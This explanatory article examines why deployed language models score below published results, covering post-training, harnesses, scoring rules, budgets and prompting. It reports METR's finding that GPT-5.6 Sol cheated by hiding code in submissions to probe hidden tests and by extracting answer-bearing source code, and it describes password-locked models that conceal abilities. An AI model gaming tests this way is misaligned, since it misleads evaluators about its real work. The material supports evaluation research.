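# Elicitation gaps in deployed language models, and what prompting, LoRA and fine-tuning can recover

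## Base models, post-training and what an elicitation gap is

An elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a language model can reach and the performance a given user or test gets from it. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Roger and Greenblatt, who study how models might conceal abilities, describe it as making an AI perform a task competently without a huge amount of additional training. A gap can arise at many points because the developer takes a network that has learned to predict text, trains it further, and then puts software around it to make the product people use.

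### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it continues the text as a document containing that question might continue, so it may write an answer or more questions from the same exam.

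Post-training is all training after that stage, and it turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, give the quantities for one open model with 16 billion parameters. Pre-training took 7.1 trillion tokens. The developers then trained on roughly 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, extended the model to longer documents, and took the result as their base model. Post-training used about 2.9 million worked examples, 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and just under 30,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The term "base" is loose, though, because the pre-training corpus already included a collection of assistant-style examples.

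Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on worked examples, which are inputs paired with the desired outputs. This raises the probability of those outputs, token by token. After enough training, the model answers questions instead of continuing documents.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs themselves and needs no separate scoring model. The preferences don't have to come from people. In the Instella pairs, the better answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion.

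When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correctness directly instead of using the learned score. Liu and colleagues applied this to instructions that software can verify. At each step, the model produced eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and training made the responses that followed the instructions more likely.

The order and number of these stages can vary, so two "post-trained" models may have been trained very differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again on the model's own best outputs, and reinforcement learning again. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers another open model, describes starting reinforcement learning from SFT checkpoints and comparing versions with and without DPO.

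### How far training moves a model

Developers often want reinforcement learning to improve a model without dragging it far from where it began, and for that they need a measure of distance. The usual one is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible answer, multiply the new probability by the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and add up the results. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and after training gives them 90% and 10% of the time. In base-2 logarithms:

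0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

The measure is not symmetric. A move from 90/10 back to 50/50 comes to about 0.74 bits.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the common objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

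new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If the original model gives an answer 1% of the time, and that answer's reward is one point higher than that of every other answer, training with β at 1 raises its share only to about 2.7%. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, about 148, and the share rises to about 60%. Training can therefore make a rare behaviour the usual one without adding anything the model could not already produce. A low β also lets probability concentrate on a few high-scoring answers, which is one possible cause of mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output.

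### What stands between the weights and the user

Training leaves a set of weights. The deployed model, the one outsiders can use, is those weights together with a good deal else.

Temperature is a number that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, they have 98.8% and 1.2% at temperature 0.5, and 75% and 25% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which practitioners call greedy sampling. Liu and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning at temperature 1.0 but tested the model at 0.6, with a second setting that excluded the least probable tokens. Someone who runs the same weights at 1.0 samples from a different distribution and would probably get a somewhat different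 score.

The chat template is the fixed layout that turns a conversation into a single string of text for the model. It uses special markers to show where the system instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Post-training examples use this layout, so the markers become part of the cue for behaving as an assistant. If a user sends the model a question without the template, or with another model's template, it may ramble or answer badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. Most chat services apply the template automatically, and users who want base-model behaviour can't try omitting it.

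The operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Models differ in how much they were trained on system prompts; Liu and colleagues removed all system messages from their SFT conversations. Longer tasks also use a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs it on a task. Many papers call this a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". Finally, some safeguards are external filters that screen inputs and outputs, while others are refusal behaviors that post-training has put into the weights. Fine-tuning can change the refusal behaviors but not the external filters.

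### A score belongs to a model and its set-up

METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, question answering and similar work. With the same simple harness, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%. Better tools, and a trained scorer that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step, raised the release version to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Two public harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one on the same model. GPT-4 is out of date, but few studies separate the effects of post-training and harness so cleanly. The 5% may understate what the base model can do, because METR spent only a day or two on its prompts and thought that more effort would probably narrow the difference.

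A harness can matter far more than it did there. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best public result known to use that model was 62.2%. The top harnesses often included prompts written for this benchmark, such as instructions on isolating the bug and retrying, and they tended to use more computation. So some of the extra 29 points reflect what the harness's builders knew about the test. Someone who types the same bug reports into a chat window doesn't get those prompts or retries.

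Even a developer's own figures depend on the test settings. *Apertus 1.5* measures progress during reinforcement learning by testing the model with thinking mode off and output capped at 4,096 tokens. A user who switches thinking on is testing the model under different conditions. A score means little without the template, system prompt, sampling settings, harness and budget used to produce it.

### Ability, willingness and measured performance

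A low score can mean that the model cannot do the task, that it did not try, or that the test did not register what the model did.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of ability. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to exhibit the capability, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found. It also excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can elicit.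 "Latent ability" is a broader term for any ability that is present in the weights but does not show under ordinary prompts.

Willingness is shorthand for whether the model makes a real attempt, and implies nothing about motives. In companion guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) lists ways a model can fail to make one: it refuses on ethical grounds, wrongly claims that it cannot use the internet, or does part of the job and suggests that somebody else finish it. METR classes these as "spurious" failures, along with faults in the test such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, and advises evaluators to fix them and run the task again. Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept counts as a "real" failure because it has no obvious fix. METR calls these categories informed guesses and had not tested whether failures actually fall into them.

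Measured performance also depends on how many tries the test allows. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether repeated sampling can produce a correct answer at all. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is about 63%. Whether that counts as being able to solve the problem depends on whether the user can recognise the right answer among the hundred.

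### The gap and the share of it recovered

Measuring a gap takes two scores on the same test. The default is what the user gets before trying anything. The reference is the best result anyone can point to, perhaps the developer's published score or that of an earlier base version. Once the user has tried a remedy there is a third score, the one reached, and the share of the gap recovered is:

(reached − default) / (reference − default)

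Say the default is 20%, the reference is 80%, and the user reaches 62% after fine-tuning. Then (62 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 42 / 60, so the user has recovered 70% of the gap.

The formula has the same form as "performance gap recovered", a measure from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the three scores it uses: the lower score comes from a small model trained on correct labels, the ceiling from a large model trained on correct labels, and the score in between from the large model trained on the small model's labels. The 2023 experiments often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks with the largest models, but usually only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

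That ceiling came from an experiment designed to supply one. A user with a deployed model seldom has a ceiling that reliable, and the reference is only the best result so far. If someone later gets 90% from the model in the example, the share of the gap recovered by the user's 62% falls to 42 / 70, or 60%, even though the user's score hasn't changed. The share can also exceed 100% if the user beats the reference. When the default and reference scores are close together, ordinary noise in either one can change the percentage a lot, so the three raw scores should always accompany it.

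### Eliciting and teaching

Training that raises a model's score from 20% to 62% may have brought out an ability the model already had or given it a new one. Training that gives a model an ability it lacked is called teaching. The starting score does not show which happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that both can improve with more data.

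The training method doesn't settle whether post-training added a behaviour or elicited one the model already had. Li and Liu argue that the common view of SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is misleading. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach the student behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a tight KL penalty may only make existing behaviour more frequent. They propose asking whether the behaviour was already within practical reach of the original model, given some budget for sampling and search. This seems the right question, but the answer depends on the budget. Most users couldn't draw enough samples to find a solution that appears once in ten thousand, though a laboratory could. Li and Liu offer the idea as a diagnostic, with no single way to estimate it.

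Donoway and colleagues try to measure how much information training adds to a model. They express the model's error on an example in bits, so giving the right answer a probability of one quarter is an error of two bits. They add up the error on each training example just before the model trains on it, then subtract the finished model's expected error on the same number of fresh examples. If the errors on four training examples are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model's error is 0.5 bits on each new example, the model has absorbed 4 − 2 = 2 bits of usable information. They also divide the total by the number of trainable weights, which is relevant to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that trains a small added matrix product while the original weights stay frozen. They support their approach with proofs and toy models, and warn that a quick early drop in error may show only that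 the model has learned the answer format.

Greenblatt and colleagues built test models whose hidden abilities are known in advance. Researchers train these password-locked models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and a much weaker one when it does not. Because the experimenters know the ability is there, they can tell whether an attempt to elicit it has failed, as Krasheninnikov (2024) explains in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the work. The score with the password also provides a reference for the gap formula that does not depend on finding a good prompt. Roger and Greenblatt concede that these models are an imperfect stand-in for an ordinary deployed model that underperforms by accident. Password-locked models have trained on actual examples of the good behaviour, which may make them easier to unlock.

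## Finding out why a published result does not appear for an outside user

Unlike the builders of a password-locked model, an outside user of a commercial model has only a published result to go on. Most reasons for failing to reproduce that result have nothing to do with hidden abilities. The user may have a different model, a different harness or a smaller budget, or may count successes differently. These are easier to check than anything inside the model, so it makes sense to rule them out before working on prompts or paying for fine-tuning.

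### Changing one thing at a time

The user first lists the conditions of the published run: the exact model name and date, the set of tasks, the harness, the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers), the money or time allowed per task, the number of attempts, and the rule for counting a success. The user then lists the same conditions for their own run. Each difference between the lists is a possible cause. Next, the user picks a set of tasks, runs them under their current conditions, and saves every transcript. The user then changes only one condition to match the published run and runs the same tasks again.

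Small tests are noisy. On 20 tasks with a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs of that size has a standard error of about 16 points, so a rise from 45% to 55% may be luck. Comparing the runs task by task removes some of the noise, because the hard tasks are usually hard both times.

The checks below start with those that take the least work and money. Finding out which model produced the result mostly takes reading. The user can then rescore saved transcripts and check them for refusals without running the model again. A new harness requires engineering and new runs, and a larger budget makes every run more expensive.

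### Whether it is the same model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of new mathematical results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that they came from an internal model that the public cannot use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid tier of OpenAI's chat service. That comparison could mislead subscribers, because someone who lets ChatGPT Pro think for three hours matches the computation but uses a different model.

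OpenAI wrote that it was working to release the model, but gave no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI has not named the model, and cites Scientific American as reporting that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. So outsiders can't repeat the runs, and failing to get one of these proofs from a released model is not evidence that the released model has an elicitation gap. OpenAI has since launched other models, including GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) does not connect that model with the manuscripts.

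The manuscripts also contain only results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Anyone trying to reproduce one is therefore starting from a selected success, which even the original model might not repeat on a second try.

It also helps to check whether the result still stands. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after publishing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. A user who spent that day failing to reproduce the faulty argument would not have been missing a valid result.

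An outside user may be testing a different model from the one in the published result, even if the two have the same name. METR (2026) received two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for testing, the final checkpoint and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. Companies also switch off old versions on announced dates, so the version behind an older score may no longer exist. Some services also pass certain requests to a fallback model. According to International Business Times, the leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a 122-task benchmark of professional work, left nine tasks out of Claude Fable 5.2's score because a fallback model had been used on them. Where a service reports which model produced each answer, the user should save that information with the transcript.

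### Rescoring the saved answers

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

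METR's time horizon estimate for the same runs depends on how cheating attempts are scored. METR's usual rule counts them as failures, which gives about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most here, and The Decoder points out that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR also believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might see a different rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it, though METR says it did not change any conclusions in response.

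If a user has seen the figure of 270 hours and the model then fails at a job that would take a person two days, there may be no gap to explain. Under METR's usual rule, the model succeeds less than half the time on two-day jobs. The user can check by scoring the saved answers by the published rule and reading some of the transcripts, since an automatic score can't always tell a solution from an exploit.

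The answer format a test accepts can matter just as much. FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, accepts only proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result not yet in Lean's library. A model could find a correct proof, run out of money while translating it, and score zero. OpenAI's October collection includes manuscripts with no Lean version, so its successes are not directly comparable with those on Epoch's benchmark.

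### Refusals and safeguards

The saved transcripts also show whether the model made a real attempt or an external filter stopped it. Developers sometimes give outside testers a version with fewer safeguards, so the public version may refuse tasks that the testers' version completed.

One way to check is to give the public model harmless tasks that need the same skills at about the same difficulty. If it does well on those but refuses the original tasks, the refusals probably account for the gap. In that case, the model has the ability but the developer restricts who may use it and for what, so a user with a legitimate need has to ask the developer for access.

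### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by playing. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with human players. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports headline scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

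The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, in which software replaces older material with a summary when the conversation grows too long.

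The two headline scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize's full results make a fairer comparison possible:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
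| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With effort held the same, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at "max" and 45 points at "high". It was also cheaper at every setting, so a user can't assume that the better result cost more.

The results also expose a weakness in changing one thing at a time. Suppose a user runs Astra on the Standard harness at low effort, gets 17.5%, and wants to know why the published score is 99.9%. Switching the harness first raises the score by 80.5 points, and raising the effort to "high" then adds only 1.9. If the user raises the effort first, that step adds 37.3 points and the harness adds 45.1. Effort matters a great deal when the model keeps losing its reasoning, and hardly at all when it doesn't. When two factors both seem to matter, the user should run all four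 combinations before saying how much each one explains. (Effort doesn't behave simply on the Standard harness anyway. Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little, and ARC Prize does not explain why.)

An earlier experiment by OpenAI shows why the lost reasoning matters so much. In the summer of 2026, ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and replacing the truncation with compaction raised the score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth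 as many output tokens.

Both runs used the same weights, so this gap can be closed without training. OpenAI changed both settings and did not publish a separate score for each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either one. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, which it considers nearly equivalent because most of the text is game grids that take about one token per character. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way.

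According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using standard settings, without any provider's special features, keeps the comparison between companies fair. That is a good reason to keep the Standard harness for ranking models. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a model can do, because it comes from a setup closer to how OpenAI runs its models in its own products.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that Astra's 99.9% was widely reported alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still very large, but a good part of the apparent jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the change of harness.

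Other companies' models may gain as much. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and readers would need to confirm that both scores come from the same set of games before relying on it. Tools also make scores harder to compare. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and for one maze game it built a route-finder and a program to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats results like these as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help.

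A user who writes software around a model's API (the interface through which programs call it) should therefore check what happens to the reasoning between requests. OpenAI recommends using its models through the Responses API rather than the older Chat Completions API, with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. For Anthropic's models, each stored block of thinking records which model produced it, and a model can read its own blocks but only some of those from other models, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Software that changes models partway through a task could lose earlier reasoning without its author noticing.

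### Budget and number of attempts

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI's staff then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. They report that it solved five across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

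The extra spending may not explain the three additional solutions, because the budget per attempt, the number of attempts and the agent set-up all changed together. Epoch AI says that the larger count is not a benchmark score. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark, gives enough detail to separate some of the causes.

The clearest evidence about budget comes from a pricing accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the benchmark software charged the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had spent between $545 and $572. In the same run, Astra disproved Erdős problem 1, a question from 1931, at a true cost of $405, though the software recorded less than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the disproof because it had exceeded the spending limit, but the same attempt, with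 the same model and harness, would have counted as a success under a higher limit.

The other two extra solutions depended on repeated attempts as well as money. Astra proved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, for $363 and $617. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, a user who tries once will fail two times out of three, but a user who tries three times has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of succeeding at least once. Three attempts are too few to estimate the success rate well, but they are enough to show that a single failure is weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem.

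A model can fail on a small budget even at problems it solves reliably with a larger one. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. Only two would have finished under a $100 limit. All four attempts at problem 126 also succeeded, but each cost at least $154. These counts assume that the model would have worked the same way with less money, and it might not have. The agent could see its remaining budget, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that it paced its work accordingly. Because of the pricing error, its display showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300.

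A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts. Five failures are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The model's success rate on most of these problems is probably much lower, but five attempts at any one of them aren't enough to show that.

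Published results often leave out the figures that a user would need for this comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not", and they add that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computation spent. Without that information, results on the same 68 conjectures are confusing. The total solved by anyone had reached 17 by 29 October, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI's October collection accounted for many of them. Comparing that total with Astra's official two also means comparing different models, budgets and procedures.

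Recording what each successful attempt cost can help a user judge whether to raise the spending limit. If some attempts succeed only near the limit, a higher limit will probably produce more successes. If all the successes come early and the remaining attempts use up their budgets without progress, more money is less likely to help.

### Differences inside the model

Suppose the user matches the published model, scoring rule, harness and budget, and sees no refusals, but the result still does not appear. The remaining explanation is a difference in how the model behaves. The ability may depend on a format or context that the user's prompts lack, such as a chat template. Password-locked models are an extreme, artificial case of this. Post-training may also have narrowed the output so much that the right answer almost never comes up. Or later training may have damaged the ability, so that an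 earlier version of the model could do something the current one can't.

These explanations can all look the same in a transcript. To tell them apart, the user has to intervene in the model's output or its training, and the possible interventions depend on what kind of access the user has.

| Access | What the user can do | What this helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Change the wording, format and examples; repeat a prompt many times | Whether the ability depends on context, and whether a good answer ever appears |
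| Sampling settings | Make the choice of tokens more or less random | Whether the settings are hiding answers that the model would sometimes give |
| Token probabilities | Read the probability that the model gives to each token | Whether a known right answer is unlikely or almost impossible, even if it never appears |
| Prefilling | Write the first words of the answer and let the model continue | Whether the model can do the task once it is past its habitual opening |
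| Fine-tuning service | Train on examples through the provider's system | Whether a little training brings the ability out |
| Weights | All of the above, plus a free choice of template and training method, and a look at the model's internal workings | Whether the ability survives in the network, and what changed since the base model if its weights are available too |

The user can calculate the probability of a rare answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, instead of sampling thousands of answers in the hope of seeing it. This works best when the right answer is short and has only one likely wording.

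Commercial providers have been withdrawing some of this access. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 2 July 2026, organisations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, including new customers, cannot start a training job. From 6 January 2027, existing customers won't be able to start one either. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. According to a reply in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, retirement means the day that model goes offline, not the earlier day when OpenAI marks it as deprecated.

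Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the sampling settings temperature, top-k (which limits the choice to the k most probable tokens) and top-p (which limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that the model will ignore these settings. But an unofficial guide, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says Anthropic's API returns an error if a request uses them, and also if it uses prefilling. The guide is a weak source, so a user should test the settings and prefilling directly.

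After an error, the user knows that the test did not run. If a service instead ignores the setting without warning, the user might try five temperatures, get similar answers each time, and wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the model. Some of Anthropic's other models seem to have kept these controls. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 refer to requests that change temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which implies that this model still accepts them.

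Anthropic has also limited forced tool calls, which many harnesses use to make a model call a tool instead of replying in text. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 return an error when a request tries to force a tool call. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic advises developers to explain in the prompt when the tool applies. A harness written for an older Claude model may therefore fail on a newer one for reasons unrelated to ability.

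Users of an open-weights model have every kind of access in the table, and no provider can withdraw it later. Someone who can't answer a question with the access a closed model allows may have to study it on an open model, but the two will have been trained differently, so the answer may not apply to the closed one.

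## Trying prompts, examples and steering before changing the weights

If the ability is still missing once the model, harness, scoring rule and budget all match, the easiest thing left to change is the input text, which anyone with a chat window can do. Steering changes the model's internal state while it runs. It requires access to the weights but doesn't change them, so the user can switch it off at once.

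### Instructions, examples and prefilling

A clear instruction states the task, the standard expected and the form of the answer. It helps most when saved transcripts show the model misreading the task, stopping early or answering too briefly. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of a reasonable prompt limits what the instruction can include. A user can ask for a complete proof with every step justified, but if the prompt also contains the key lemma, a correct proof no longer shows that the model could have found the lemma itself.

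Worked examples take a little more effort. The user puts a few inputs with good outputs before the real question, and the model continues the same way. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains this as Bayesian updating, in which training on many kinds of text gives a model prior probabilities for which kind a given text is, and the prompt is evidence that updates them.

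Suppose a model treats a bare quiz question as 99% likely to come from a document with careless answers and 1% likely to come from one with careful answers, and each correct worked example is three times as likely to appear in a careful document. Each example then triples the odds on "careful", which rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 27 to 99 (about 21%) after three examples and 729 to 99 (about 88%) after six. The six examples have changed the model's usual behaviour without teaching it anything about the subject. But if the model never learned to produce careful answers of this kind, the starting odds are zero, and no number of examples can raise them. Genewein and colleagues conclude that prompting has some limits that only changes to the weights can overcome.

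Prefilling is useful when a model usually opens with a one-line verdict, because the user can start the answer with the first step of a calculation and the model will continue from there. It requires open weights or an API that accepts a partly written answer.

A user can also format the whole prompt like a document from the base model's training data. To request code, for example, the user writes the top of a source file, including the imports and a description of the function, and leaves out the body. Ideally, the prompt goes to a model that continues text without a chat template, usually one with open weights or one offered through an older completion service. A chat user can paste the same document into a message, but the template's markers still surround it.

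### A chess ability that depended on the prompt

In chess, for example, the layout of a prompt can matter a lot. Websites and databases hold many games written as plain lists of moves in a format called PGN. If a prompt contains the first half of one of these lists, the natural continuation is the next move.

*[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum post, describes a November 2024 experiment in which the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program, on its lowest difficulty setting. Nearly all of them played terribly. The exception, as Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) also reports, was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older model that continues a text instead of replying in a conversation. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had already connected this model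 to an online chess site and found that it could beat him.

Dynomight ran the open models at temperature 0.7 with compressed weights, and OpenAI's models at their default settings. Each OpenAI model had up to ten tries to produce a legal move. If they all failed, the software chose a legal move at random, so some of the bad moves were not the model's own. A single space at the end of the prompt made the open models play much worse. This is probably because many tokens include the space before a word, so a prompt that already ends in a space forces the model to continue with an unusual token.

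The forum post lists Dynomight's four possible explanations: instruction training destroys an ability that large base models have, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen more chess games, the models' architectures differ, or different kinds of training data compete with one another. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes a second round of experiments that helped to choose between them, in which Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct without changing its weights. The two most effective changes were including three examples of a game so far with a valid next move and having the model repeat the entire list of moves before adding its own.

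The second trick probably works because the model picks its move right after writing out a game record, so its answer again continues a familiar kind of document. Giving the models a list of the legal moves, however, made them play worse.

These results count against the idea that chat training had destroyed GPT-4o's chess ability. They don't show how much of the original ability the prompts recovered, because outsiders couldn't test GPT-4o's base version and the comparison used a different, older model instead. The forum post also notes that the difference between base and chat models was much smaller in other companies' model families. When Willison wrote, no model from outside OpenAI had shown any talent for chess. He suspects the training data is the reason, since OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 was trained on chess games in PGN format, including only those by players rated 1800 or higher.

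Prompts already made a difference with the first ChatGPT. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that, with the right prompt, the model played at an Elo rating of about 1000 and its first 20 to 30 moves were consistently legal.

Newer models still make illegal moves. In benchmark figures from July 2026, the best language model forfeited up to 8.5% of its games this way, and weaker frontier models forfeited up to about a third. Given Dynomight's experience, it would be unwise to treat these rates as the models' limit without trying other prompts.

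### What a prompt can change inside the model

Prompts seem to work well when the model has already learned the skill and badly when it hasn't. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for this, based on how attention works.

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. At each position, an attention head compares the current token with the tokens it has access to and gives each one a score, using a rule set during training. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted average of the vectors those tokens supply.

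A prompt placed before the content adds more tokens to look at. It takes some of the attention, but it does not change the scores of the content tokens relative to one another. If the prompt receives a share α of the attention, every other weight shrinks by the same factor:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α)

Say a head gave three words of the content weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a prompt then takes half of the attention. The three words now get 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6:3:1. No prompt can make this head prefer the third word to the first. With a prompt of one token, the head's new output is

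new output = α × (prompt's vector) + (1 − α) × (old output)

so the prompt pulls the old output in a fixed direction, and the content affects only how hard it pulls. Full fine-tuning can change the scoring rule itself and reverse the order of the three words.

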